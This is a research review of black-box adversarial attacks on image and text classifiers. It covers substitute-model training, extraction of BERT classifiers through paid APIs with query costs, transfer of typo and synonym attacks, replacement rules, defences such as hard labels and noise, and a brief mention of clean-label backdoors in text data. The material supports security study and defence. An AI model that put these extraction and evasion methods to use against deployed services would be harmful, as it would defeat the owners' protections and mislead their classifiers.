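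The attack keeps Papernot's algorithm and changes only the starting data. The attacker replaces the training images' original labels with labels from the victim, then trains and augments as before. The 2019 paper calls this the mixed attack, and later papers call it adaptive because the substitute learns the behaviour of whatever defence protects the victim.

*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) gave the attacker 1, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the training set. The original attack used 0.3 percent, or 150 of 50,000 images, according to *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of black-box attacks.

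All these experiments used images. One victim classified images from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training photographs in ten classes such as cat and truck. The other classified images from Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 grey-scale training images of clothing. Both victims were about 93 percent accurate. The substitute was always the same small network with four convolutional layers. The researchers altered 1,000 test images that the victim had classified correctly, so their figures are attack success rates.

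They also tried newer ways of altering the images. The fast gradient sign method takes one large step, while the momentum iterative method takes $T$ small ones and remembers the directions of earlier steps:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x c}{\|\nabla_x c\|_1}, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + \frac{\varepsilon}{T}\, \mathrm{sgn}(g_{t+1})$$

Here $c$ is the substitute's loss, and $\mu$ sets how much of the earlier directions to keep. If a pixel's gradient points up in nine steps and down in the tenth, the accumulated $g$ still points up. This should make the attack less likely to follow small quirks of the substitute. The attack took ten steps, and both methods seem to have had the same total limit of 0.05 of the pixel range on CIFAR-10 and 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST. Papernot's main results used a limit of 0.3.

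### How success changed with the share

The table gives the attack success rate against victims with no defence. In the last row, the attacker had all the training images with their original labels, but sent no queries and made no synthetic images.

| Attacker's share of the training set | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, momentum | Fashion-MNIST, one step | Fashion-MNIST, momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
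| 1% | 24.9% | 20.7% | 71.0% | 52.5% |
| 25% | 44.9% | 40.3% | 89.2% | 86.5% |
| 50% | 57.7% | 57.4% | 86.8% | 89.3% |
| 75% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 80.5% | 88.6% |
| 100% | 66.6% | 74.1% | 76.6% | 88.9% |
| 100%, no queries | 55.7% | 61.6% | 57.1% | 64.9% |

On CIFAR-10, more data helped across almost the whole range. On Fashion-MNIST, the momentum attack was already close to its highest success rate with a quarter of the data, and the one-step attack became less successful beyond that point. So training a substitute on more of the victim's data does not always make attacks built on it more successful.

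The change of method explains only a small part of the gain. On CIFAR-10, the one-step attack alone improved by 42 points between the smallest and largest shares. Momentum added 7.5 points at the full share but did worse than the single step at the 1 and 25 percent shares.

A third method, named after Carlini and Wagner, looks for the smallest change that fools the substitute. On CIFAR-10 it succeeded less than 2 percent of the time at every share. Its examples probably lie just past the substitute's boundary, so they fail if the victim's boundary is slightly further away.

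The experiment does not separate the effect of real data from the effect of queries, because a larger starting set also produces more synthetic images. The attack ran for four training rounds and doubled the set between them. If it did so for every share of the data, the attacker with 1 percent of CIFAR-10 went from 500 images to 4,000, and the attacker with all of it went from 50,000 to 400,000. The second attacker therefore had a hundred times as many real images and made a hundred times as many queries.

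The last row gives some idea of how much the queries helped. On Fashion-MNIST, an attacker with a quarter of the images and access to the victim did much better than one with all the images and no access. On CIFAR-10, the momentum attack with all the images and no queries (61.6 percent) did slightly better than the one with three quarters of the images plus queries (60.8 percent). The 2019 paper concludes that when both attackers have all the images, the attack without queries is never stronger. Its figures for the Carlini–Wagner method contradict this, though that method rarely transferred with or without queries.

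### Weak attackers make defences look strong

The amount of data an attacker has also affects how researchers judge defences. One earlier defence used several networks, each trained on adversarial examples built against the others. Its designers attacked it on CIFAR-10 with 150 starting images, which they expanded to 2,400, and succeeded about 27 percent of the time. In 2019, Mahmood and colleagues attacked the same defence with the full training set, and their best attack succeeded 63 percent of the time. The extra data may not account for the whole difference, because they also used the momentum method where the designers had used a single step.

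In the 2020 study, seven of nine defences lowered the success of the full-data attack by less than 25 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, both exceptions could refuse to classify an image that looked manipulated. Mahmood and colleagues point out that refusing also deprives the attacker of training data, since the substitute learns nothing from an image without a label. The stronger one cut the momentum attack's success from 74.1 to 7.4 percent, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 17 points.

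Later image papers examined which data helps, as well as how much. *Delving into Data* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2021) criticised earlier methods for copying the victim's knowledge without exploring what kind of data improves transfer. *Exploring Effective Data for Surrogate Training Towards Black-box Attack* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) found that training images that resemble other classes are more useful than images that make the classes more distinct. This finding fits Papernot's aim of placing queries near the victim's class boundaries.

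### The nearest equivalents on text

Nobody seems to have repeated the varying-share experiment on text, though several attacks use parts of its design. *SemAttack* (2022) describes an attack that normally needs the victim's gradients. To use it on a black-box model, the attacker trains a student model on the victim's output probabilities and attacks the student.

*Improved and Efficient Text Adversarial Attacks using Target Information* (2021) modifies *Explain2Attack*, which trained its substitute on a different dataset with that dataset's own labels. The new version replaces those labels with the victim's predictions. The attacker can query the victim with texts from the other dataset or with the test sentences that the attack will later alter. The second option trains the substitute on the same sentences used to test the attack, so its results would probably overstate how well the attack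 works on new text.

### Copying BERT classifiers with reviews and news

The closest test of data volume on text comes from He and colleagues, who copied BERT classifiers and then attacked the copies. Their four victims had training sets of very different sizes:

- Trustpilot (called TP-US in the paper): the sentiment of US customer reviews, 22,142 texts.
- Yelp: whether a review is positive or negative, 520,000 texts.
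- AG News: the topic of a news story, out of four, 112,000 texts.
- Blog: the topic of a blog post, out of ten, 7,098 texts.

The attacker queried each victim with Amazon reviews or with articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and trained a copy on the probabilities the victim returned. The number of queries ranged from a tenth (0.1x) to five times (5x) the size of the victim's training set. The table gives the accuracy of the copies on each task's real test texts.

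| Task (victim's accuracy) | Queries | 0.1x | 0.5x | 1x | 5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot (85.5%) | Reviews | 80.0% | 84.2% | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| | News | 79.2% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 85.5% |
| Yelp (95.6%) | Reviews | 92.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| | News | 88.2% | 89.8% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| AG News (94.5%) | Reviews | 86.6% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 91.3% |
| | News | 89.1% | 89.8% | 90.5% | 92.3% |
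| Blog (97.1%) | Reviews | 36.8% | 84.6% | 88.2% | 92.8% |
| | News | 18.0% | 32.9% | 83.1% | 87.6% |

When the attacker instead sent the victim its own training texts without their labels, the copies scored 94.5 to 96.8 percent on the last three tasks, about as well as the victims. On Trustpilot the copy scored 86.5 percent, a point higher than its victim.

Text from a related source always did at least as well as text from a distant one, and the difference was largest when there were few queries. The same multiple of the victim's training set can also mean very different numbers of queries. For Blog, 0.1x is about 710 queries, too few to teach a model ten topics. For Yelp, it is 52,000, more than Blog's 5x. An attacker would do better to set a budget in queries than in multiples, and they probably don't know the size of the training set.

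### What five times the queries did for transfer

To attack a copy, He and colleagues used its gradients to find the words that most affected the prediction, then put typos in them. The typos included missing, added or swapped letters, slips to a neighbouring key ("oh" became "0h"), misspellings based on sound ("egg" became "agg"), and common errors from Wikipedia. This attack differs from word substitution, although a reader can usually still tell what the text means.

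The transfer experiments used only one query source for each task, news for AG News and reviews for the other three. The results therefore show how the source of the text affects a copy's accuracy, but not how it affects transfer. The experiments also left out the 0.1x and 0.5x query budgets, where extra data improved accuracy most.

| Task | Copy's accuracy below the victim's at 1x | Accuracy gained from 1x to 5x | Transfer at 1x | Transfer at 5x |
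|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot | 0.2 points | 0.5 points | 48.6% | 47.3% |
| Yelp | 1.5 points | 0.9 points | 35.5% | 43.3% |
| AG News | 4.0 points | 1.8 points | 47.5% | 53.6% |
| Blog | 8.9 points | 4.6 points | 64.9% | 76.5% |

On Trustpilot, the copy already matched the victim's accuracy at 1x queries, and five times as many queries did not improve transfer. Transfer fell by 1.3 points, which is about what chance would produce with a test set of 2,767 reviews. Blog had the most room for improvement and gained the most.

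The other attacks that He and colleagues ran show the same pattern. Each cell in the next table gives transfer at 1x, then at 5x.

| Attack | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug (typos) | 18.4 → 18.2% | 18.5 → 25.7% | 25.6 → 35.3% | 52.9 → 67.8% |
| TextBugger (typos and word swaps) | 21.3 → 21.1% | 16.3 → 21.3% | 16.1 → 24.7% | 41.2 → 62.7% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 27.5 → 27.1% | 17.3 → 21.9% | 18.5 → 24.9% | 34.7 → 64.4% |
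| Typos guided by gradients | 48.6 → 47.3% | 35.5 → 43.3% | 47.5 → 53.6% | 64.9 → 76.5% |

All four attacks stayed flat on Trustpilot and improved on the other three tasks. Averaged over the attacks, the gains were about 6 points on Yelp, 8 on AG News and 19 on Blog, and they were larger on tasks where the copies had larger shortfalls at 1x. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that extra queries help only while the copy can still learn from them.

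Across tasks, however, a copy's accuracy does not predict its level of transfer. At 1x, the Blog copy was the furthest behind its victim in accuracy but had the highest transfer, while the Yelp copy was close to its victim and had the lowest. The number of classes may explain part of this, since a classifier with ten topics has more possible wrong answers than one with two.

### Two problems with the comparison

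He and colleagues present the gradient attack's lead over the other three attacks as evidence that extracting a model makes the victim more vulnerable. The lead is large, more than double in some cases. But the other attacks also have separate results for 1x and 5x, so they almost certainly ran on the same extracted copies. The rows would then differ in attack method, and comparing them gives little evidence of what extraction added.

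A fair test would use the same attack on two substitutes, one trained on the victim's answers and one not, as the translation study did for Google. Comparing 1x with 5x within a row is safer because only the number of queries changes.

He and colleagues also define transferability loosely, as the victim's error rate on the adversarial examples. They do not report how often the attacks fooled the copies, and it is unclear whether they left out texts that the victim misclassified before any change. Including those texts would matter on Trustpilot, where the victim got 14.5 percent of the original reviews wrong.

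### What the extra queries would cost

The $7.10 estimate for a full extraction is for Blog, the smallest task, at 1x and Google's prices. At 1x, Google would charge $22 for Trustpilot, $112 for AG News and $520 for Yelp. IBM's prices were three times as high.

Raising the number of queries to 5x would add four times those amounts to the cost. On Blog, an attacker would pay about $28 more and gain 11.6 points of transfer. On Yelp, they would pay $2,080 more for 7.8 points, and on Trustpilot $88 more for no gain. These sums exclude the cost of training the copy. A victim with a small training set is cheap to attack because each multiple of that set is also small.

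### Matching the victim's model

An attacker can also choose which pretrained model to start the copy from. He et al. tested several pairings on AG News, all at 1x. RoBERTa has essentially the same design as BERT but different pretraining.

| Victim | Copy | Copy's accuracy | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | BERT-large | 91.0% | 59.3% |
| BERT-large | BERT-base | 89.9% | 42.7% |
| BERT-base | BERT-base | 90.5% | 47.5% |
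| BERT-base | BERT-large | 90.7% | 37.2% |
| RoBERTa-base | BERT-base | 89.5% | 36.4% |
| XLNet-base | BERT-base | 89.3% | 34.4% |
| XLNet-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 32.7% |
| RoBERTa-large | BERT-base | 89.7% | 27.7% |

The copies' accuracies are all within 2 points, but their transfer rates range from 27.7 to 59.3 percent. The clearest comparisons use the same victim. Against BERT-large, attacks from a matching copy transferred 16.6 points better than attacks from a smaller one. Against BERT-base, attacks from a matching copy transferred 10.3 points better than attacks from a larger one, even though the larger copy was slightly more accurate. On AG News, sending five times as many queries had gained only 6.1 points.

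Krishna and colleagues advise starting from the most powerful model available. This makes sense for someone who wants an accurate copy, but it would have been the wrong choice for a transfer attack on BERT-base.

The rows for RoBERTa and XLNet are harder to interpret because each involves a different victim, and some victims may be harder to fool. RoBERTa-base and BERT-base have nearly the same architecture, yet transfer between them was 11 points lower than between two BERT-base models. If the mismatch caused that gap, then pretraining matters as well as architecture. *Explain2Attack* also reports that its attack rates changed with the substitute's architecture, and leaves the reasons to later work.

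### Returning less, or returning noise

The victim's owner can try to make its answers less useful for training a copy. One way is to change how sharp the probabilities are. Most classifiers compute a score $z_i$ for each class and turn the scores into probabilities, and a temperature $\tau$ controls the result:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

If the victim normally returns 0.94 for negative and 0.06 for positive, it would return about 0.63 and 0.37 at $\tau = 5$, and about 0.996 and 0.004 at $\tau = 0.5$. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the output approaches a hard label. The predicted class never changes, so honest customers who need only the label are unaffected.

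The other defence adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to the probabilities. If the noise is strong enough, it changes the predicted class. The table gives transfer for the gradient attack at 1x.

| Victim's answers | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal probabilities | 48.6% | 35.5% | 47.5% | 64.9% |
| Hard labels | 40.2% | 21.6% | 33.0% | 51.4% |
| Sharper ($\tau = 0.5$) | 50.9% | 20.6% | 33.1% | 61.5% |
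| Flatter ($\tau = 5$) | 58.7% | 36.1% | 53.3% | 66.7% |
| Light noise ($\sigma = 0.05$) | 55.0% | 29.2% | 40.3% | 64.0% |
| Medium noise ($\sigma = 0.2$) | 49.7% | 25.4% | 35.4% | 52.2% |
| Heavy noise ($\sigma = 0.5$) | 28.3% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 32.8% |

Hard labels reduced transfer by 8 to 15 points across the four tasks, more on each task than the attacker had gained from making five times as many queries. The copies' accuracy fell by less than a point on three tasks and by 2.6 points on Blog, which agrees with Krishna and colleagues' finding that hard labels do little to prevent copying. They give somewhat more protection against transfer attacks, although at least a fifth of the adversarial examples still transferred on every task.

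Flattening the probabilities backfired, raising transfer on all four tasks. Flatter probabilities may reveal more about how the victim ranks the less likely classes, which would help the copy imitate it. The rise was negligible on Yelp, which has only two classes.

Light and medium noise lowered transfer on most tasks but raised it on Trustpilot. Only heavy noise sharply reduced transfer on every task, but it also severely degraded the victim model's performance.

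| Accuracy | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim without noise | 85.5% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Victim with heavy noise | 63.2% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 62.2% |
| Copy trained on the noisy answers | 82.7% | 92.5% | 89.0% | 81.8% |

The copies were more accurate than the noisy victim models whose outputs they were trained on. Random errors vary from text to text, so a model trained on thousands of them probably still learns the correct answers. On Blog, the owner's model would get more than a third of ordinary posts wrong, while the attacker's copy was right 82 percent of the time.

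The transfer rates under heavy noise also need careful interpretation. The noisy Trustpilot victim misclassified 36.8 percent of unaltered reviews, but its reported error rate on altered reviews is only 28.3 percent. An attack is unlikely to make the victim more accurate, so He and colleagues probably measured transfer against the victim without its noise, or counted only some of its errors. An attacker facing the noisy service would see more wrong answers than the table suggests, many of them caused by the noise.

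## 2020–2021: Which text models share weaknesses

He and colleagues' results suggested that a substitute should resemble the victim, but they had trained each substitute on its victim's outputs, and some substitutes differed from their victims in several ways. Yuan et al. (2021), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, studied the effect of model design separately. They trained 63 text classifiers on the same data and measured how well adversarial examples built on one model, without querying the victim, fooled another.

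In 2019, Zhang and colleagues reported that text attacks lost much of their success when moved to another architecture or dataset. Evidence on which models share weaknesses was still thin, because most papers tested transfer on only a few models. For example, *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) built 1,000 adversarial examples on a small convolutional network, then tried them on three other convolutional networks and an LSTM, a common kind of recurrent network. Two of the convolutional networks had one extra layer each, and the third had a different activation function (the simple formula a network applies to its intermediate values). Such a test can compare attacks, but it does little to help an attacker choose a substitute.

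### One difference at a time

The 63 models varied in four ways:

- Tokenization is how a model cuts text into units, such as whole words, single characters or the word pieces that BERT uses.
- Architecture is the type of network, such as an LSTM or a Transformer.
- Embeddings are the vectors that represent the units. A model can learn them from scratch or start from a ready-made table.
- Size, or capacity, depends on choices such as the number of layers.

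To measure the effect of one factor, Yuan et al. compared models that differed in that factor. They also needed to know how well examples transfer when the design is identical. Two training runs of the same model start from different random numbers and end with different weights, so even between them some examples fail to transfer. The transfer rate between two such runs serves as a base rate, and the effect of a factor is the gap

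$$\text{gap} = T_{\text{same design}} - T_{\text{one factor different}}$$

Suppose 62 percent of examples transfer between two runs of one LSTM, but only 40 percent transfer to an LSTM with different embeddings. The gap for embeddings would be 0.22, or 22 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

One of the attacks in the study was PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary that groups words by meaning. Like TextFooler, it starts with the most promising words, but it ranks them differently. It scores each word by multiplying two drops in the correct label's probability, one from masking the word with an "unknown word" marker and one from replacing it with its best synonym. In an invented news story, masking "oil" lowers the probability by 0.30 but its best synonym lowers it by only 0.05, so the score is 0.015. Masking "crisis" lowers it by 0.20 and its best synonym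 by 0.15, so the score is 0.03. PWWS therefore changes "crisis" first, although "oil" matters more to the classifier.

The results below are for PWWS on AG News.

| Factor that differed | Gap in transfer |
|---|---|
| Tokenization | 0.286 |
| Architecture | 0.197 |
| Embeddings | 0.085 |
| Size | 0.066 |

A mismatch in tokenization reduced transfer more than four times as much as a mismatch in size. This is plausible because tokenization determines how a word swap changes the model's input. A word-level model treats "flaws" and "flaw" as separate entries, unrelated until training relates them, whereas a character-level model receives the same four letters in both. If a rare synonym is missing from a word-level model's dictionary, the model treats it as unknown and loses its meaning, whereas BERT breaks it into familiar pieces and may still infer roughly what it means.

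The ranking depends partly on which options the researchers compared, since changes in tokenization and size have no common unit. For instance, He and colleagues found that, after extraction, a mismatch in the size of BERT alone reduced transfer by 10 to 17 points. The factors are also hard to separate completely. A character-level model cannot use a table of word vectors, so changing the tokenization usually changes the embeddings too.

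### Attacks on BERT carried over to LSTMs better than the reverse

Transfer also depended on which of the two models the attacker used as the substitute. Examples built on an LSTM fooled BERT 19.0 percent of the time, while examples built on BERT fooled the LSTM 35.7 percent of the time.

One possible reason is that BERT is harder to fool. An attack on BERT has to find stronger swaps or make more of them, and these may also fool an LSTM. An attack on an LSTM can stop after a small change that has little effect on BERT.

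Another possible reason is that the LSTM makes more mistakes even without an attack. Yuan et al. do not describe removing texts that the target already misclassified, and including such texts would raise the apparent transfer rate for the less accurate model. The size of this effect would depend on the dataset. Among the models that Liu and colleagues trained for *SEP-Attack*, the LSTM was about 3 points less accurate than BERT on AG News, but 13 points less accurate on short film reviews.

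In *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) attacked BERT and a BiLSTM, which reads a text in both directions, and tested each model on the texts altered to fool the other. Their attack starts from the original text and repeatedly makes the best single change available. It can replace a word, restore an original word, or exchange one replacement for another.

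| Dataset | BERT, original texts | BERT, texts built on BiLSTM | BiLSTM, original texts | BiLSTM, texts built on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 90.8% | 77.5% | 89.1% | 79.4% |
| SST-2 (film-review sentences) | 90.3% | 64.3% | 83.8% | 59.1% |
| SNLI (inference) | 89.6% | 58.9% | 84.4% | 49.7% |

Measured by accuracy after the attack, examples built on BERT did more damage than examples built on the BiLSTM on two of the three datasets. But the BiLSTM was less accurate to begin with. On SST-2, BERT lost 26.0 points and the BiLSTM lost 24.7, so the apparent advantage of building examples on BERT disappears. The advantage remains on SNLI, where BERT lost 30.7 points and the BiLSTM lost 34.7. On IMDB, examples built on the BiLSTM did more damage. These losses are rough estimates, because each attack used only texts that the model it was built on classified correctly, and the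 other model is probably better than average on those texts.

Some later work also supports using stronger substitutes. *Adversary for Social Good* (2023) altered social media posts so that classifiers could not infer the writer's gender, age or location. It compared four recurrent and convolutional models trained on the same data, and examples from the more complex models tended to transfer better. As a target, a plain convolutional network was relatively easy to fool whichever model the examples came from.

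*Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants altered texts in the victim's training data. The attacker used a substitute model to choose which texts to alter. Texts chosen with an LSTM generally worked less well against Transformers, especially on IMDB. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) worked well as substitutes for one another. An attacker who knows only that the victim is probably a Transformer would therefore do better with one of these than with an LSTM.

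### Searching for a good group of substitutes

An attacker who does not know the victim's tokenization or architecture can attack several substitutes together, as an ensemble, instead of relying on one. The attacker combines the substitutes' predictions as if they came from one classifier.

In the invented example below, three substitutes start out confident in the correct label, and the attacker is choosing between two swaps.

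| Swap | Model A | Model B | Model C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First swap | 0.30 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Second swap | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

An attacker who has only model A would choose the first swap, which exploits a weakness that B and C do not share. The second swap has the better average. It lowers all three probabilities and is more likely to work on a fourth model.

The 63 models can form nearly 68 million different groups of six, too many to test one by one, so Yuan et al. searched them with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm scores a population of candidate groups, then combines the best ones and makes random changes to produce the next generation. A group's score, or fitness, is higher when the adversarial examples it produces fool many models. The search therefore looks for models that work well together, which may not be the models that work best individually.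 Given the pairwise results, a mixture of tokenizations should be more useful than several sizes of one network.

Attacks built on larger groups of models transferred better, but the gains flattened above six models. Each extra model also adds work, because the attacker has to run every candidate swap through every model in the group.

Yuan et al. conclude that the ensemble's examples can fool almost all existing models. The fitness score is probably a little too high, because the search selects the ensemble that does best on the models used to score it. A similar ensemble might do somewhat worse against a new kind of model.

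### Rules instead of a search

The ensemble still needs a separate search for every text. Yuan et al. went further and extracted general rules of the form "replace this word with that one", known as HAWR rules. To score a possible rule, they measured how far the replacement lowered the ensemble's log-likelihood for the correct label, which is the logarithm of the probability that the ensemble gives it. If a swap lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.45, the log-likelihood falls by

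$$\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.45 = 0.69$$

A swap that lowers the probability from 0.60 to 0.30 counts the same as any other swap that halves it. The best rules are the replacements that cause large falls. A swap that makes a classifier more likely to call a review positive is useful only against negative reviews.

Once attackers have the list, they can look up the words of a new text and make the listed replacements without access to the victim or running the substitutes again. On AG News, these rules succeeded 69.0 percent of the time across all the models, compared with 69.1 percent for an attack that queried its target an average of 176 times per text. For 1,000 texts, that attack would make 176,000 queries, which would cost about $176 at the Google prices that He and colleagues used.

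The rules succeeded only 33.0 percent of the time on BERT, far below the average across models. That average depends partly on how many easy targets the collection contains. The BERT figure is more relevant to an attacker facing a modern pretrained classifier. Both figures may be a few points too high, because they may include texts that the models already got wrong.

A fixed rule ignores the rest of the sentence. A list of word pairs treats "charge" the same way in a story about a court case as in one about a phone battery, even though the word means different things. Liu and colleagues criticise the rules for ignoring such differences in meaning. When they re-ran the method in 2026 with ten tries per text and a limit on edits, it succeeded only 22 to 24 percent of the time on AG News.

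### Why "flaws" became "flaw"

Surprisingly, one list of replacements can fool models with very different designs. Yuan et al. trace these replacement rules partly to bias in the training data, where a word may appear more often in one class than another for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. Classifiers trained on those texts learn the association, whatever their architecture.

They measured this with pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

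$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log_2 \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\, p(c)}$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the share of texts that contain word $w$ and belong to class $c$. In an invented set of 1,000 reviews, half are positive, and 20 contain a certain word. If 15 of those 20 are positive, then $p(w, c)$ for the positive class is 0.015, compared with $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$ if the word and class were independent. The PMI with the positive class is $\log_2 1.5$, or about 0.58. For the negative class it is $\log_2 0.5$, or −1.

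One rule replaces "flaws" with "flaw". This slightly alters the grammar and barely changes the meaning, but the two forms have very different associations in the training data.

| Word | PMI with the first class | PMI with the second class |
|---|---|---|
| flaws | 6.478 | 0.000 |
| flaw | 2.086 | 6.408 |

(The paper appears to have printed 6.478 and 6.408 in each other's places. The order here matches the differences it gives beside them.)

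The swap lowers the association with the first class by 4.392 and raises that with the second by 6.408. A classifier that relies on these associations will shift towards the second class, although a human reader would see the same criticism or praise. An attacker can exploit this shift without knowing anything about the network.

The direction of these changes is easier to interpret than their size. Under the formula above, PMI cannot exceed 1 with two equally common classes, or 2 with four equally common classes. A value of 6.478 would require a class that made up about 1 percent of the texts or less. The published values therefore probably use a different scale.

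This kind of bias also helps explain why the rules did worse on BERT. Pretraining probably helped BERT learn that "flaw" and "flaws" mean the same thing. A small network trained only on the labelled texts has much less evidence about a word that appears in only a few of them.

The same rules are useful for defence. Yuan et al. propose using them to diagnose models. A developer can apply the rules to their own test texts and see which harmless replacements change the model's answer. The developer could then add training examples that balance the replacement word's association with each class.

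### What the shared training set contributes

All 63 models were trained on the same data, which makes the comparison between designs cleaner but favours the attacker. If "flaw" were not more common in one class of the victim's training texts, the replacement might have no effect. In practice, an attacker may not have the victim's data, and the study doesn't measure how far transfer would fall without it.

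Subtracting the base rate does not remove this advantage. Two runs of the same model share training data, as do two models with different tokenizations, so the data's contribution cancels out of the gap. The gap of 0.286 is therefore the drop in transfer from a tokenization mismatch when the attacker has the right data. The remaining transfer may come from biases in the data, changes that would confuse any model, or swaps that alter the correct label.

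In an early experiment on digits, Szegedy and colleagues found that altered images transferred far better between networks trained on the same half of the data. This suggests that shared data can matter a great deal, but the experiment used only three networks, and the effect on text may be larger or smaller.

*A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) separates attacks on models that process computer programs into three settings. The substitute may be trained on the victim's exact training set, on different data from the same distribution, or on data from a different distribution. The 63-model study falls in the first setting. The survey describes the third as especially practical when developers build their victims from public pretrained models, since an attacker can download the same model without knowing what the developer later trained it on.

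More recent work suggests that models can be vulnerable to the same inputs without sharing internal representations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) compared attacks on raw images with attacks on the numbers inside an image classifier. Attacks on raw images worked about as well, or slightly less well, on other models. Attacks on the internal numbers failed on other models, even ones with an identical architecture. Attacks on language models through soft prompts, which are vectors placed before the text that need not correspond to any words, also worked almost only on the model used to build them. These results fit the idea that an attack transfers when it exploits patterns in the data that several models have learned, since each model can represent the same pattern differently. A replacement rule is written in words, so it does not depend on those internal differences.

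### Learning which words matter from another dataset

*Explain2Attack* tested a substitute trained without the victim's data. The attacker instead trains it on labelled reviews from a related source, such as Yelp reviews of businesses when the victim classifies film reviews. People use many of the same words to praise a restaurant and a film, so a substitute trained on business reviews should give some indication of which words matter in film reviews.

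The substitute consists of a selector network, which picks a few words from each review, and a second network, which predicts the label from those words alone. Training the two together teaches the selector to choose the words that carry the most information about the label. The attacker then discards the second network and uses the selector's scores to rank the words in a new text.

The substitute replaces only the queries that TextFooler uses to rank words. The attacker still tries synonyms on the victim and reads its probabilities, so the method is a direct attack helped by a substitute, and its success rates are not transfer rates.

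| Victim and dataset | Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Queries per text | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, IMDB | TextFooler | 11.9% | 980.5 | 18.7 |
| BERT, IMDB | Explain2Attack | 11.3% | 873.5 | 22.0 |
| BERT, short reviews | TextFooler | 13.6% | 181.6 | 4.2 |
| BERT, short reviews | Explain2Attack | 13.3% | 184.1 | 4.8 |
| LSTM, IMDB | TextFooler | 0.04% | 500.2 | 7.6 |
| LSTM, IMDB | Explain2Attack | 0.06% | 440.5 | 11.3 |

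Explain2Attack and TextFooler were about equally successful, but Explain2Attack needed fewer queries in every combination of victim and dataset except one of the eight, BERT on short reviews. The reduction was largest on long texts, as expected, because TextFooler makes one ranking query per word.

But Explain2Attack saved fewer queries than it should have by removing the ranking stage. IMDB reviews average 215 words, so ranking the words in one takes about 215 queries, but Explain2Attack saved only 107 against BERT and 60 against the LSTM because it tried more synonyms. It also changed more words than TextFooler in all eight combinations, which suggests that word importance learned from another dataset is a less exact guide to which words affect a particular victim model's predictions.

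The published figures also use whichever substitute dataset worked best for each victim, and an attacker would not know in advance which one to choose. The comparison includes no attack that tries words in random order, so it is hard to tell how much the substitute contributed. Every task was to classify reviews as positive or negative, and reviews from two sources are likely to share much of their vocabulary. The results don't show whether a substitute trained on, say, restaurant reviews would help against a news topic classifier.

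## 2023–2025: Generated and unlabelled text instead of training data

Even a substitute trained on restaurant reviews needs labelled reviews. Between 2023 and 2025, several groups tried to remove that need by generating training texts, learning from the output of older attacks, or using unlabelled text. Their reported success rates are high for attackers with so little information, but they depend heavily on how many tries each attack had and how much of the text it changed.

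### A generator in place of a dataset

The idea came from work on images. *DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trained a substitute without any real images. A generator network turns random numbers into images, the victim labels them, and the substitute learns to give the same answers. The generator learns to make images on which the two models disagree, so the substitute keeps getting examples it has not yet learned. Generators tend to produce a narrow range of images, so Zhou and colleagues designed theirs to let them control the labels. A model hosted on Microsoft's Azure platform misclassified 98.35 percent of the adversarial examples built with this method.

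Chen and Shen (2023), in *A Data-Free Substitute Model Training Method for Textual Adversarial Attacks*, adapted the method to text and called it DaST-T. The training loop has the same parts:

1. The generator produces a batch of random texts.
2. The attacker sends them to the victim and records its labels.
3. The substitute trains on the labelled batch.
4. The generator produces new texts, and the loop repeats.

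DaST-T adds a data augmenter that helps the generator cover the range of possible texts quickly, which speeds up the substitute's training. The attacker then runs existing white-box attacks on the substitute and sends the altered texts to the victim model.

Training a generator is harder for text than for images because the generator outputs discrete words, so the gradient cannot pass directly back to it from the substitute.

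Chen and Shen report that DaST-T attacked text classifiers more successfully than other black-box methods and with fewer queries. Their comparison does not show how much the generator contributes, though. Krishna and colleagues had already copied a BERT sentiment classifier to within three points of its accuracy using random words, which require no trained generator. Training one is worthwhile only if its texts produce a better substitute than the same number of random-word queries.

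### Learning from other attacks

An attacker can also skip the substitute and learn directly from adversarial examples that already exist. Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *CT-GAT*, trained a model to rewrite a text the way successful attacks had rewritten others. They started from BART, a language model that had learned to restore damaged sentences, and trained it further on pairs from the TCAB benchmark. Each pair consists of an original text $X$ and an altered version that fooled a classifier. Training maximises the probability of the altered version, one token $u_i$ at a time:

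$$\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{<i}, X)$$

The pairs came from three hate-speech datasets and three sentiment datasets. The adversarial texts in them had fooled BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers, using attacks that included word swaps, typos and mixtures of the two. CT-GAT learned to combine these changes. One of its outputs changed "help" to "assistance" and "enron" to "en ron". Others replaced letters with similar-looking ones from other alphabets.

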